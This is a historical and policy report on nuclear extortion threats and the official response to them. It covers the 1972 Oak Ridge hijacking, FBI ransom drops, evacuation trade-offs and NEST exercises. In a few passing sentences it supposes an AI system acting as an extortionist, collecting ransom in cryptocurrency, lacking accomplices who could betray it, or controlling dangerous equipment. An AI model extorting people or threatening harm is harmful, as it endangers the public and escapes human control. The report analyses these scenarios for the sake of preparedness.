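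In Boston in 1974 and New York in 1975, the FBI used fake ransoms that anyone who opened the package would have recognized immediately. An extortionist with a real bomb might then have set it off. The trick was therefore safest if the threat was a hoax or if agents could arrest the extortionist before the package was opened.

The New York demand would also have been hard to collect. An American banknote weighs about one gram, so $30 million in $20 bills would weigh 1.5 tonnes, and the extortionist would have needed a truck to take it away.

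Nobody collected either package. That made a hoax more likely, but it was fairly weak evidence, because a real extortionist might also have stayed away after noticing the police. Suppose 60 per cent of real extortionists and 20 per cent of hoaxers would come for the money. An uncollected package would then be half as likely if the threat were real (40 per cent) as if it were a hoax (80 per cent), so it would lower a 6 per cent probability of a real threat to about 3 per cent.

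The two sides also need a way to arrange a drop. In 1977, someone threatened to poison Miami's water supply with botulism toxin. NZPA's *Extortionist threatens to poison reservoir* reports that the FBI used advertisements in two newspapers to try to arrange delivery of a $1.6 million ransom, but failed and heard nothing more. An extortionist who took payment in cryptocurrency, whether a person or an AI system, would not have to come to a drop site.

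### Negotiating for time

Many governments have a policy of making no concessions to terrorists. In *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism*, a paper for a conference sponsored by the CIA and the Pentagon, Jenkins (1979) pointed out that governments had developed these policies for cases in which terrorists could kill only a limited number of hostages. He thought a credible nuclear threat would force governments to reconsider, and that they might have to negotiate and make limited concessions, if only to delay the extortionist while they gathered information.

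The value of a delay depends on what officials can do with it. One more day could be decisive if searchers have a list of addresses, as they did in the Union Oil case, but it would help much less if they had to search a whole city without leads. Negotiation can also provide those leads. When the Orlando police asked for proof in 1970, they identified the schoolboy from the handwriting in the reply. Asking for a sample of the nuclear material would be even more useful, because most hoaxers could not provide one.

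Refusing to talk is also politically risky. Jenkins noted that when governments refused to negotiate and hostages died, people often blamed the government as much as the terrorists. A leader who expects the same blame may want to be seen negotiating even when the assessors think the threat is probably empty.

### Why a nuclear bomb may buy very little

Jenkins doubted that even an extortionist with a real bomb could get much for it. He made the argument briefly in 1977 and developed it in 1979.

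He thought that threatening to kill thousands of people was out of proportion to a demand to free a handful of prisoners. That is a good reason to doubt that the extortionist would carry out the threat, but a government might still give in, because a small concession is easier to make than a large one. The hijackers who threatened Oak Ridge in 1972 received a ransom. The American extortionists who asked for $100,000 or $200,000 chose sums that their targets could afford.

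Very large demands fail for a different reason. Jenkins argued that no government would agree to abolish itself, even under a nuclear threat. The 1977 Washington letter came close to such a demand by calling for the break-up of great fortunes and new management for large companies, and the government did not comply. This part of the argument is convincing, but it does not cover intermediate demands. Jenkins himself thought terrorists might ask for millions of dollars, the release of prisoners or a humiliating speech on television.

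Changes in policy are harder to extort because a government can reverse them once the danger has passed. The extortionist would have to maintain the threat, and Jenkins doubted that a group could do so for long without being discovered or betrayed. If the risk of discovery or betrayal were 5 per cent a week, the group would have a 7 per cent chance of lasting a year (0.95^52). The real risk is unknown, but John Birges avoided arrest for almost a year after the Harvey's bombing. An AI system might have no accomplices to betray it. Jenkins's argument hardly applies to a demand that a government can meet in two days.

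The government has less reason to give in if the extortionists will keep the bomb, because the danger will remain, but they can no longer enforce the deal once they surrender it. This is a serious problem for a group that wants a new law or a change in foreign policy. It matters much less to a group that wants cash or prisoners flown abroad, since the government cannot easily take those back. The Washington letter writers claimed to have a second device, which would have let them give up one and keep the other, but the government would then have had less reason to make a deal because the threat would have remained.

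Jenkins thought that even when the demand was for money, extortionists could not easily collect billions of dollars from a government that agreed to pay. He made one exception to his general scepticism, arguing that the Palestinians might benefit from simply having a bomb because they had a political organization, a constituency and international support.

Jenkins was persuasive about lasting political gains, but less so about a single concession that a government can make quickly and cannot undo. Officials should therefore take a modest demand more seriously than a grand one if the other evidence is equally strong.

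### Why someone might try anyway

Nuclear extortion can attract groups even if it is a bad strategy. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post argued in *Prospects For Nuclear Terrorism* (1987) that the restraints on using a nuclear device for extortion were much weaker than those on setting it off. A group that feared the public's reaction to mass killing could tell itself that it only intended to make a threat. The restraints on a plausible hoax were weaker still, because it required no bomb. Post was puzzled that there had not been more such hoaxes and expected them to become more common.

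Post also thought that terrorist groups made worse decisions than their members would alone. Many members depended on the group for their sense of identity and were afraid to disagree, so the group could talk itself into a risky plan. He supported this with interviews with West German terrorists and an experiment in which US Army groups chose riskier policies than their members privately preferred. None of these people was planning nuclear extortion, so his conclusions about it are informed speculation. The available counts of threats are too inconsistent to test his prediction about hoaxes.

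Post's argument is compatible with Jenkins's, because a group can get attention even if its demands are not met. Post noted that experts usually advise senior officials to stay out of terrorist incidents, but that officials could hardly stay out of a plausible nuclear threat. Their involvement would itself be a success for the group. Even weak threats can reach the White House. An FBI telegram about the Washington letter, in a file released by the CIA (1977), lists the White House Situation Room among its recipients.

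If Post was right, a group that makes a nuclear threat may be unwilling to carry it out, which gives negotiators some leeway. But a badly made bomb could still go off by accident.

### What to tell the public

When the CIA received the report of a stolen Soviet weapon on its way to New York in October 2001, the White House kept the report secret to avoid a panic. According to TIME, Rudolph Giuliani, then the mayor, said nobody had told him. An official later confirmed the magazine's account, Police1 reported. TIME also reported that senior FBI officials did not know.

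The report was false, so keeping it secret probably spared New Yorkers a frightening few weeks. If it had been true, the city's hospitals and fire department would have had no chance to prepare. Officials would face the same choice between secrecy and warning after an extortion letter.

Publicizing a threat also carries risks. Jenkins expected news of a credible threat to make some people flee before being told to evacuate, leading to some looting and perhaps a few accidental deaths. The news would probably also inspire several false threats, each of which officials would have to assess. A warning that gave the time of an explosion but not the place could disrupt a whole city.

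The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania supports part of this prediction. NEST's measurements helped persuade state and federal leaders not to order a general evacuation, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits the team with saving lives as a result. But officials cannot fully control who leaves. After the governor advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave, about 140,000 people left the area.

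Evacuations can be deadly. When about 2.5 million people fled Hurricane Rita in Texas in 2005, around 100 died in the process, including 23 nursing home residents whose bus caught fire. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after evacuation.

The evidence that a warning would cause panic is weaker. Disaster researchers have generally found that mass panic is rare. In January 2018 officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. Many people were terrified and did not know where to go, but there was no mass panic. If given clear instructions, the public would probably cope better than the officials in 2001 feared.

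American guidance for a nuclear explosion is to "get inside, stay inside and stay tuned". People should go into the nearest solid building, preferably to the basement or the middle, and stay there for at least 24 hours unless the authorities tell them otherwise. The main purpose is to protect people from fallout, which is most dangerous in the first hours. Cars give little protection, so a late evacuation could leave thousands exposed in traffic. If a deadline were only an hour or two away, telling people to shelter could be safer than telling them to drive away, although it would not save those closest to the bomb.

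### Evacuate or stay silent?

A simple example can compare the expected cost of evacuating with that of saying nothing. Suppose an extortionist threatens to set off a 10-kiloton bomb in a district of one million people. The example assumes that:

- the bomb would kill 100,000 people if nobody left, which is TIME's figure for lower Manhattan
- an evacuation would prevent three-quarters of those deaths
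- one evacuee in 25,000 would die, roughly the rate during Hurricane Rita, for a total of 40
- the evacuation would cost $650 million, equivalent to another 50 deaths if preventing one death is worth $13 million

The evacuation therefore costs the equivalent of 90 deaths even if there is no bomb. If *p* is the probability that the bomb is real and goes off, the expected costs are:

silence = 100,000 × *p*

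evacuation = 90 + 25,000 × *p*

| Probability of an explosion | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 deaths | equivalent to about 93 deaths |
| 6 per cent | 6,000 deaths | equivalent to 1,590 deaths |

Evacuation is better if the probability is above 0.12 per cent, or about 1 in 800. A crude home-made bomb would probably be much smaller. Jenkins reported that a device of a few tenths of a kiloton could kill 10,000 to 20,000 people in the most crowded part of New York. With 15,000 deaths, the threshold rises to 0.8 per cent, but the better choice does not change in either row.

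The result depends heavily on how the extortionist would react. Suppose there is a 6 per cent chance that the bomb is real, but its owner is reluctant to kill and would set it off only one time in ten if the authorities stayed silent. Staying silent would then lead to 600 expected deaths. If the same person would always set the bomb off when an evacuation began, before anyone had escaped, evacuating would lead to about 6,000. Officials therefore need the psychologists' opinion of the extortionist, as well as the physicists' opinion of the bomb, before they order an evacuation.

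## The 1972 hijackers who threatened Oak Ridge

On Saturday 11 November 1972, three armed men circled the nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in a hijacked airliner and threatened to crash it there unless they received $10 million. The decision to evacuate a city after a nuclear bomb threat depends largely on how likely it is that the bomb exists, but in this case officials knew that the hijackers had the plane.

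### A quarrel with Detroit

The hijacking grew out of a dispute between its leader, Louis Moore, and the city of Detroit. Brendan Koerner, who wrote a history of the period's hijackings, profiled Moore for Slate in 2013. Moore was 27 and had sued the city for police brutality. In October 1972, Detroit police arrested him and his friend Henry Jackson for sexual assault. Both men called the arrests retaliation for the lawsuit. They posted bail and fled with Moore's half-brother, Melvin Cale, who had escaped from a halfway house.

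On the evening of Friday 10 November, the three took over Southern Airways Flight 49 soon after it left Birmingham, Alabama, with about 30 passengers and a crew of four. The co-pilot, Harold Johnson, heard a scuffle behind him before a man burst into the cockpit pointing a gun at a flight attendant's head, according to Wagner's *Co-pilot recounts 30-hour airline hijacking*. The hijackers had smuggled their weapons aboard in a raincoat. They wanted $10 million, ten parachutes, ten bulletproof vests and a White House letter declaring the money a "government grant", apparently hoping the letter would let them keep it.

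Koerner calls these demands unprecedented. That may be true of the letter, but the Federal Aviation Administration's *Aircraft Hijackings and Other Criminal Acts Against Civil Aviation* (1983) lists a man who demanded $100 million in June 1970. Ransom demands were also common by 1972. Of the 31 hijackings and attempts on American aircraft that the agency lists for that year, 19 involved a ransom demand, though none of the other ransom demands that year was for more than $2 million.

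The hijackers first wanted Detroit to pay. According to WPLN's public radio account *A hijacking tale* (2025), they circled the city for an hour and a half while its leaders tried to talk things through by phone. Fog then prevented a landing, and the plane went to Cleveland. Once it left Michigan, people on the ground began to treat the hijacking as the airline's problem. Southern was a small carrier and did not have $10 million. In Toronto it offered $500,000, which Moore refused. "If we don't get what we want, we're going to bomb Oak Ridge," he told the company by radio.

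### The deadline

Moore had grown up in nearby Knoxville and would have known what was at Oak Ridge. The site had a national laboratory with several research reactors and two large plants, Y-12 and K-25, that had enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. According to the laboratory's magazine, the ORNL Review (1992), the plane circled the site for two hours on Saturday, flew to Lexington, Kentucky, for fuel, and was back in less than an hour. The hijackers then set a deadline of 1 p.m.

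The Atomic Energy Commission shut down the reactors and sent everyone home except the security forces. This was easier because it was 11 November, Veterans Day, and few people were at work. The town was already holding a civil defence drill.

### Two million dollars that looked like ten

While the plane circled Oak Ridge, Southern collected about $2 million in cash. Koerner writes that the money weighed about 150 pounds and that the airline gambled on the hijackers being too impressed to count it. At about a gram a note, that is roughly 68,000 banknotes, which one person counting a note every second would need 19 hours to count. Weighing the money would have revealed the shortfall, since the $10 million the hijackers had demanded would have weighed 750 pounds in the same mix of notes.

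The hijackers agreed to land at Chattanooga, where they took the money without noticing that most of it was missing. They handed out bundles of cash to the passengers and crew. The captain and co-pilot alone received $300,000, according to Koerner.

The payment ended the danger to Oak Ridge, and the site reopened at 3 p.m. The hijackers had promised to release the passengers at Chattanooga but kept them aboard and ordered the pilot to fly to Cuba. Airlines had long assumed that a hijacker who got everything he asked for would let everyone go, and had considered occasional ransoms cheaper than searching every passenger.

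### Shots at Orlando

Fidel Castro came to Havana airport to negotiate, but the hijackers disliked what he offered and left again. The plane landed for fuel at an Air Force base near Orlando, Florida, where FBI agents shot at its tyres to keep it on the ground. The hijackers shot Johnson, the co-pilot, in the arm and forced the captain, William Haas, to take off on the damaged landing gear.

The agents' decision is hard to defend, because the FBI had tried the same thing a year earlier with terrible results. In October 1971 a man hijacked a small chartered plane in Nashville and stopped for fuel in Jacksonville, Florida. According to the appeals court ruling in *Downs v. United States*, 522 F.2d 990, the pilot warned that intervention would be disastrous. The agents refused to provide fuel, disabled an engine with rifle fire and tried to flatten the tyres. The hijacker then killed the pilot,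 his own estranged wife and himself. In 1975, too late to guide the agents at Orlando, the court held that the FBI had been negligent. The Nashville Scene's *A Nashville hijacking 38 years ago set the standard* presents the case as a model of how not to handle hostage negotiations.

Flight 49's ninth landing, in Havana, was rough but successful and came 29 hours and 12 minutes after the hijacking began, according to Ultimate70s' *Sunday November 12, 1972* (1972), a digest of the day's news. If the hijackers took over at about 7:20 on Friday evening, the hijacking ended at about 12:30 on Sunday morning. Cuban soldiers arrested the three men and seized the ransom, which Cuba returned to the airline. All the passengers and crew survived.

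A Cuban court sentenced Moore and Jackson to 20 years and Melvin Cale to 15. (The Federal Aviation Administration lists Moore under the surname Cale.) Cuba returned the three men to the United States in October 1980. An American court then sentenced Jackson to 25 years and the half-brothers, Moore and Cale, to 20 each.

### What a crash could have done

A crash could not have caused a nuclear explosion, although WPLN suggests that the hijackers hoped for a mushroom cloud over East Tennessee, and Koerner calls the episode a "flirtation with nuclear catastrophe". Some of Oak Ridge's research reactors used highly enriched uranium, so the usual explanation that reactor fuel is too dilute does not quite apply. But their fuel was in thin plates separated by water, and the chain reaction depended on that water to slow the neutrons. A crash that scattered the plates or drained the water would tend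 to stop the reaction. A bomb has to bring nearly pure uranium together extremely fast and hold it there, which a collision would not do.

The real danger was a release of radioactive material from the fuel. The amount would have depended on the reactor's power and on what the plane damaged.

The Oak Ridge Research Reactor ran at 30 megawatts, according to *Building 3042, The Oak Ridge National Laboratory Research Reactor*, a history by UCOR, the company cleaning up the site. A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. The amount of short-lived radioactive material, such as iodine-131, in a reactor's core is roughly proportional to its power, so the Research Reactor held about 1 per cent as much as a large power reactor. The High Flux Isotope Reactor, which some accounts name as the target, ran at about 100 megawatts and would have held about 3 per cent.

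Shutting the reactors down reduced the danger further. Radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, but an hour later the heat is down to about 1 per cent of full power, or 0.3 megawatts for a 30-megawatt reactor. The building's three pools held about 150,000 gallons of water. If a third of it surrounded the core and started at 30°C, the heat would take about two days to bring it to the boil. The fuel would therefore have been unlikely to melt soon unless the crash broke the pool or the cooling system.

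The impact of a DC-9 could have broken walls and pipes, and the fire could have carried radioactive particles into the air. A 35-tonne plane flying at 150 metres a second has about 390 megajoules of kinetic energy, a fifth of the energy of the dynamite at Harvey's casino. Five tonnes of burning jet fuel would release more than 500 times the plane's kinetic energy, although over minutes rather than in an instant.

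In the best-known test of an aircraft against concrete, in 1988, Sandia drove a Phantom fighter into a massive block at about 480 miles an hour. The aircraft disintegrated and barely damaged the block. This suggests that very thick concrete can withstand such a crash, but the research reactor stood in an ordinary-looking building with three storeys above ground. The ORNL Review notes that a containment vessel, the sealed structure around a reactor, could hold in melted fuel from reactors below 400 megawatts, but this referred to accidents inside the reactor. A plane could damage the containment itself.

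A direct hit would most likely have killed everyone on the plane, started a serious fire and caused local contamination. A larger release was possible if the crash drained the pool and the fire reached the fuel. At the K-25 plant, which processed uranium as a gas, the main danger would have been chemical, because the gas forms a toxic acid in moist air.

Hitting one building would also have been difficult. There is no sign that any of the hijackers could fly an airliner, and a pilot ordered to crash has little reason to obey, since he would die either way. But the hijackers could have shot the pilots or seized the controls during a low pass, and the Commission could not rule that out.

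### Nothing to find or disarm

NEST did not exist in 1972, and it could have contributed very little even if it had. Its assessors would have had no letter to analyse for signs of bluffing. The plane was in plain view, and the crew could confirm by radio that the men on board were armed. The Federal Aviation Administration later recorded that the hijackers' three grenades were dummies, while the ORNL Review describes the men holding grenades with the pins pulled. Even an expert who had spotted the fakes from the ground could not have called off the alert, because the hijackers also had three pistols and the plane itself was the weapon.

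A credibility assessment would have been useful mainly for judging whether the hijackers would carry out their threat. They had asked for parachutes, bulletproof vests and a letter protecting them from prosecution, which suggests that they expected to live. A psychologist might reasonably have advised that they were unlikely to crash the plane on purpose. But the men had been drinking and had been awake all night, and officials had only hours to decide.

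The weapon was the plane itself, so searchers had no hidden device to find, and bomb technicians could not reach the plane in the air. The FBI could try to disable it only after it landed, when agents tried to shoot out the tyres. An AI system that already controlled dangerous equipment would leave officials with a similar problem. At Oak Ridge, the Commission could still make the target less dangerous, so it shut down the reactors and cleared the site. The reactors were back at full power two days later, a small disruption compared with what the precaution might have prevented.

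Nobody was clearly in charge of the response. Detroit's leaders handled the demand until the plane left, and the airline then decided how much to offer. The Commission controlled the reactors, Haas had to judge what the hijackers would tolerate, and the FBI decided to shoot. Congress later divided responsibility more clearly. According to a 1978 Justice Department opinion, the Federal Aviation Administration directs the response while a hijacked aircraft is in flight, and the FBI is responsible for the rest.

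### Screening every passenger

American airports began screening all passengers and their hand luggage on 5 January 1973, eight weeks after the hijacking. Koerner calls this a direct response to the Oak Ridge threat, and CFR Education, the Council on Foreign Relations' teaching site, also links the two.

The hijacking probably influenced the timing of universal passenger screening more than the idea itself. Since February 1972 the government had required airlines to screen at least some passengers, using metal detectors, searches or a profile of typical hijackers. Pressure to do more was already building, and on 29 October, less than two weeks before Flight 49, four armed men had hijacked another airliner to Cuba. Flight 49 undermined the airlines' main argument against universal screening, because Southern paid the ransom and the passengers were still held hostage for another half a day.

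Hijackings then fell from 31 in 1972 to two in 1973. Screening explains only part of the drop, because the decline had begun before Flight 49. The Federal Aviation Administration's list has 28 cases by the end of July 1972 and only three in the next five months. At that slower rate, there would still have been about seven in 1973. One of the two that did occur was on 2 January, before universal screening began, and the other involved a privately chartered helicopter. No one hijacked an American airliner during the rest of the year, which is good evidence that the new measures helped.

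### The agreement with Cuba

Within weeks, on 15 February 1973, the United States and Cuba also agreed that each would either return hijackers or put them on trial. The two governments had discussed hijacking since 1969 without reaching a deal, but Flight 49, a damaged airliner that landed twice in Havana, gave both a reason to finish the talks. Hijackers could no longer count on refuge in Cuba. Because this change came so soon after screening began, it is difficult to separate the effects of the two measures. Cuba withdrew from the agreement after terrorists bombed a Cuban airliner in 1976.

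### Protection of nuclear sites

There is much less evidence that the hijacking changed security at nuclear sites. Greene and Skipper (1992), in *History of the Laboratory Protection Division*, record that Oak Ridge added cameras, alarms and fences during the 1970s and bought new weapons for its guards. They do not mention the hijacking as a reason, and none of these measures would stop an aircraft. The measures fit better with the fear of theft and armed attack that was shaping national policy by 1974, after the Munich attack and Taylor's warnings.

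For the next three decades, keeping hijackers off planes was the main protection American reactors had against a deliberate crash. After September 11, 2001, regulators could no longer assume that a hijacker wanted to survive. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring designers of new power reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crashing into the plant. The rule did not require owners of existing plants to rebuild.

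## Exercises and what they exposed

Nobody was clearly in charge when hijackers threatened Oak Ridge in 1972. Exercises let agencies find such problems when no lives are at stake. NEST has held them since its early years, when it ran drills such as NEST-77. Because no American team is publicly known to have faced a real improvised nuclear device, exercises also provide most of the evidence on how a full response would work.

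### What an exercise can test

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis. In a command post exercise, headquarters staff send messages and give orders, and the people running the exercise, called controllers, tell them what happens as a result. In a field exercise, teams go out with their equipment. Most large exercises combine all three.

A field exercise is a good test of practical matters, such as whether the detectors arrive, the phones work and orders reach the right people. It can also test a search, because planners can hide a surrogate source, which is radioactive material that looks like a bomb's to a detector. But technicians cannot practise on a real nuclear bomb, and an actor playing an extortionist shows little about what a real one would do.

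Mistakes in an exercise also don't kill anyone. After the 1986 exercise Mighty Derringer, Walter Nervik of the Livermore laboratory complained that there had been no penalties for mistakes. He feared that people would see exercises as "more of a game than a serious test", according to the National Security Archive's *Mighty Derringer* (2012), a briefing on the declassified files.

The most senior officials may not take part in exercises at all. Jack Campbell, who handled public information for the controllers of a 1986 exercise, wrote that they had little success getting officials at the highest levels to play, though more than in earlier exercises.

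In his *"Quick Look" Report* on Mighty Derringer, William Nelson pointed out that NEST had written many procedures but had never defined acceptable performance. Without such a standard, observers can disagree about whether even a realistic exercise succeeded.

### Mighty Derringer, December 1986

The National Security Council sponsored Mighty Derringer, which ran from 3 to 12 December 1986. *Exercise MIGHTY DERRINGER* (Borg, 1986), a memo to State Department colleagues, lists three locations: Indianapolis, Washington and the Nevada Test Site, which would represent a foreign country. Planners expected about 450 people in Nevada, and more than 400 took part in Indiana.

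*Trip Report, December 7 to 13, Camp Atterbury, (Indianapolis), Indiana* (Smale, 1987) describes a scenario in which terrorists had stolen two nuclear devices from a developing country. They hid one in "Montrev", an obvious stand-in for Mexico, where their leader, "Gooch", threatened to set it off near an oil field. The other was in the United States, and investigators eventually traced it to Indianapolis.

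On 2 December, before anyone had deployed, Fred Jessen's group at Livermore reported that the terrorists seemed to have two devices, but that Livermore and Los Alamos disagreed over whether the threat was technically credible. Jessen (1987), in *Mighty Derringer Critique*, called the Los Alamos assessments "off base". He thought the assessors there had mistaken intelligence reports about a plot at an early stage for an ordinary extortion message. This is only Livermore's account, but if Jessen was right, the laboratories disagreed more about what kind of evidence they had than about physics.

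Nelson, who worked at Livermore, reported that the other players did not wait for the assessors' judgment. They behaved "as though the threat had been confirmed as real" and threw the assessment into disorder. The assessors issued their one-hour report on time but doubted whether a four-hour report was worth issuing. Some team members had heard about the deployment through an "old boy" network a day or two before the official notice.

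The players' haste is understandable, because nobody would stage a ten-day national exercise about a hoax. For the same reason, an exercise on this scale is a poor test of credibility assessment. A fairer test would mix invented threats with letters from actual hoaxes and ask the assessors to sort them.

### One bomb disabled, one still to find

In Montrev, the Army's Delta Force stormed the terrorists' site and the technical teams disabled the device. An unnamed participant wrote that the team chose a risky method to preserve evidence that could help in Indianapolis. But according to Jessen, the rush to close the Nevada site prevented a proper forensic examination, which affected the advice the second team received.

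The Nevada phase also raised doubts about the soldiers' training. In a review that Henry (1987) circulated in *Comments on MIGHTY DERRINGER*, Ray Duncan, a manager at the test site, recommended regular training for Delta Force and the FBI's Hostage Rescue Team on what could happen if they moved a nuclear device or accidentally shot it. Both units had high turnover, so a single course would not be enough.

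William Chambers, who had led the unlucky trip to Boston in 1974, was in charge of the controllers in Indianapolis. His *"Quick Look" Report, Mighty Derringer CONUS* (1986) describes a search by a limited number of teams with handheld and van-mounted detectors. They found the surrogate source in a house downtown, but could not confirm the reading when they passed the house again because of a misunderstanding about the signals for removing the source.

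The controllers had apparently removed the source too soon, so this was partly an accident of the exercise. But a real team would face the same puzzle if terrorists moved a bomb between two passes. It would have to decide whether the first reading was a false alarm or the bomb was now somewhere else, and the second possibility would be much more urgent.

The exercise then moved to Camp Atterbury, outside the city, where the Hostage Rescue Team negotiated with the terrorists and carried out a full-scale assault. The actors playing the terrorists surprised everyone by offering to use a camera and instruments to prove they had a device.

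Officials would normally welcome an offer of video and measurements of the bomb, which could settle the argument between the laboratories and give the technicians their first look at the device. But the terrorists would choose what the camera showed, and they might use the measurements to make a weak device look better than it was. Chambers considered the offer imaginative, though he suspected that the actors in the exercise had too little background information to keep the negotiations consistent.

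### The blast that followed a success

After the assault, the technicians simulated the procedure that had worked in Montrev. That procedure was the right choice only if the two devices were the same. Chambers noted that the players were less sure which features had to match, or how to check them before and after reaching the device.

The players succeeded in the simulated disablement, but the controllers still simulated the destruction of downtown Indianapolis so that hundreds of people could practise dealing with the consequences. The National Security Archive's briefing says the script ended in success and the controllers departed from it by adding the blast. Chambers's report fits better with a script that called for the explosion. The action had run ahead of schedule, so he let the players finish the disablement, then began the next phase on time "as though the render-safe had not occurred".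 Smale, in *First Impressions, Mighty Derringer, Consequence Phase*, also complained that everyone had expected a nuclear explosion and slanted their calculations towards it.

One drawback of this expectation was that, in Smale's view, the briefings for state and local officials included too little about lesser outcomes, such as a conventional explosion that scattered plutonium. Officials need to know how the advice to the public would differ for each outcome if technicians disturb a real device.

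FEMA's *Report on Montrev/Indianapolis Terrorist Situation (No. 3)* (1986), written as part of the exercise, describes a simulated one-kiloton explosion at 7 a.m. on 11 December that devastated 20 square blocks, killed 900 people and injured about 1,000. Fires burned out of control because radiation kept firefighters away. Within minutes, FEMA's staff got the governor on the emergency broadcast system to tell people to stay indoors.

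Other parts of the response went implausibly well. In the exercise, the House of Representatives had passed a $645 million relief bill by 3 p.m., eight hours after the blast, and FEMA expected the president to sign it at 6 p.m.

The radiation data were also too easy to get. The controllers based the fallout on Johnny Boy, a real nuclear test of the same size, and gave the players more than 50 sets of readings and other information. Smale warned that after a real explosion some of the data, including milk tests and good fallout maps, could arrive days later than the agencies promised. The simulated aftermath lasted little more than a day, and the players worked on it only in daylight.

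### Who was in charge of the bomb, and of the ruins

After the explosion, the FBI handed the lead to FEMA. Chambers records that the National Security Council's instructions for this change were unexpected. The teams in the field managed it smoothly, which he attributed "more to good will than good policy and procedure". Some players thought the handover had gone worse in Washington. In a meeting at FBI headquarters the next day, officials agreed that the White House should name a leader for the recovery, possibly a member of the cabinet. Clinton later made the division between the two agencies official policy in a 1995 directive.

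It was less clear who was in command beside the device. *Issues, Major Observations, Lessons Learned*, a list of comments by Vic Berniklau, describes confusion between NEST and the military bomb disposal teams in Montrev. Each had its own communications network, and the two networks sometimes gave different instructions about what to do and whom to let in. It was also unclear whether the bomb disposal teams worked for the Defense Department or the Energy Department.

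Duncan accepted that the FBI or the military should command during an assault. He wanted a formal agreement on who would take over once the area was safe for scientists. In the exercise, the senior officials worked this out among themselves, but he did not think a real team could depend on that.

Jessen described a more dangerous lapse. When the Indianapolis command post simulated a move to a safer place, nobody told the negotiators at the two sites where terrorists held hostages. He called the lack of concern for their safety "inexcusable".

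### Slow faxes and one set of equipment

Reachback depends on a fast, secure connection to the laboratories, and the connection in Indianapolis was poor. Jessen wrote that classified communications "went from bad to worse". According to Chambers, technical faults initially delayed the exchange of intelligence, and the secure fax was so slow that a backlog built up. Nelson blamed much of the trouble on badly paired wires in the telephone cable.

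Communications in Nevada were excellent, but Duncan suspected that this was because the site belonged to the Energy Department. A city threatened by an extortionist might not have secure telephone lines. Duncan wanted NEST to buy satellite equipment and to take enough experts and instruments on every deployment to a credible threat to assess a device without help from home.

Better connections would have solved only part of the problem. Duncan found that the information leaders shared at meetings was often out of date soon afterwards. Two organizations sometimes worked on the same problem and got different results. He recommended a system to log when each report arrived, where it came from, whether anyone had verified it and who had to act on it.

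The second bomb also exposed a shortage of diagnostic equipment. NEST had only one complete set, so the Indianapolis team had to manage with very little. Duncan thought two real bombs at once were unlikely, but a truck or plane crash on the way to a single bomb could leave the team just as short of equipment. He recommended buying a second set, storing it in a separate building and never carrying both in the same vehicle.

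Staff were also in short supply. After the simulated explosion, managers began sending the search teams home, although the city urgently needed people who could measure radiation. Duncan suggested training searchers to do that work. Many of NEST's founding members were close to retirement, and he wanted understudies to take the key jobs in the next major exercise while the veterans could still coach them.

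These criticisms come mostly from people who approved of the exercise. Duncan called the scenario credible, and Chambers explained that he had focused on the problems to be brief. The Mighty Derringer files are unusually good evidence because these critics were willing to list their own team's faults.

### Mirage Gold, October 1994

Eight years later, more than 800 people went to New Orleans for Mirage Gold, the final exercise in a series called Mile Shakedown. The fictional enemy was an American extremist group, the Patriots of National Unity. Time later opened its article on NEST with an exciting account of the search. Scientists with briefcase detectors fanned out through the French Quarter while planes flew overhead, and after three days they found a simulated weapon on a naval base.

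Tilden and Boyd, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, give more of the credit to the FBI. Information from a raid on a safe house led a mobile NEST unit to a shed at an airstrip, where it detected a mock bomb. The teams encased the bomb in foam and disabled it. FBI information then led them to a second bomb on a boat, which they also disarmed.

The Nevada Operations Office's report on the exercise, dated 18 February 1995, was favourable, according to Richelson. But that office managed NEST and was judging its own team. In a memo of 25 January, Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior Energy Department official directly responsible for NEST, had already questioned the integrity of the exercise and the credibility of NEST's leadership.

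Beers charged that the organizers of the Mirage Gold exercise had run it to "stack the deck" and achieve "unrealistic success". They had moved NEST's equipment and people into position beforehand and leaked the bomb's location and the type of radioactive source in it.

If Beers was right, the team was already in New Orleans and the searchers knew the bomb's location, so the exercise did not test two of the hardest parts of a real response, crossing the country and searching a city. It could still show that the technicians worked well once they reached the bomb, but it provided almost no evidence that they would reach a real one in time.

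Planners had a reasonable motive for helping the searchers, because if the search fails, hundreds of people who came to practise disabling a bomb have nothing to do. Chambers had faced a similar problem in Indianapolis, when he needed an explosion even though the players had prevented one. Beers objected to counting an arranged result as a success. A controller can record that the search failed and still move the players on to the next phase.

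Even an honest success would prove less than it might seem to. If *s* is the probability that the team succeeds, the probability of *n* successes in a row is *s*^*n*. Setting this at 5 per cent gives a lower limit for *s*, using the same method as for the record of threats:

| Successes in a row, with no failures | Lower limit for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 per cent |
| 3 | 37 per cent |
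| 10 | 74 per cent |

NEST could not afford ten exercises the size of Mirage Gold. It would learn more about its reliability from many small tests in which the players did not know the answer.

The players in New Orleans also made mistakes despite the help they received. They had drawings from the safe house that showed one bomb's firing system and could have been critical to disabling it, but they did not recognize what the drawings were. The planners had left out state and local police, although a real search would depend on them from the first hour.

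### The 1995 review

Beers asked for a full review of NEST, and an assessment team led by Duane Sewell, a former Livermore official, reported in July 1995. The team examined almost every aspect of NEST, including its management, equipment, readiness to deploy, training, exercises, intelligence and budget, and who had authority to make decisions in the field.

Tilden and Boyd write that "interagency bloodletting" followed Mirage Gold and led to a wide range of reforms. Coordination improved in both written plans and joint exercises, and they credit these changes with producing the arrangements in place on September 11, 2001.

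Even after the reforms, participants in Wild Atom, a nuclear terrorism exercise of the 1990s, still wanted the government to designate a lead agency, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Wild Atom Nuclear Terrorism*. The FBI had held that role for threats inside the country since the 1970s, so the participants may not have known the rules, or the rules may not have covered smuggling across borders. The participants also worked on one problem at a time and lost valuable time.

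### From TOPOFF to Cobalt Magnet

The next major series, TOPOFF (short for "top officials"), addressed earlier complaints that senior leaders were absent and local officials were neglected. The first exercise, in May 2000, gave players no notice and simulated a plague outbreak in Denver and a chemical attack in New Hampshire. The second, in May 2003, simulated a dirty bomb in Seattle and a plague outbreak in Chicago. Officials prepared for it with seminars and knew the outline of the scenario in advance.

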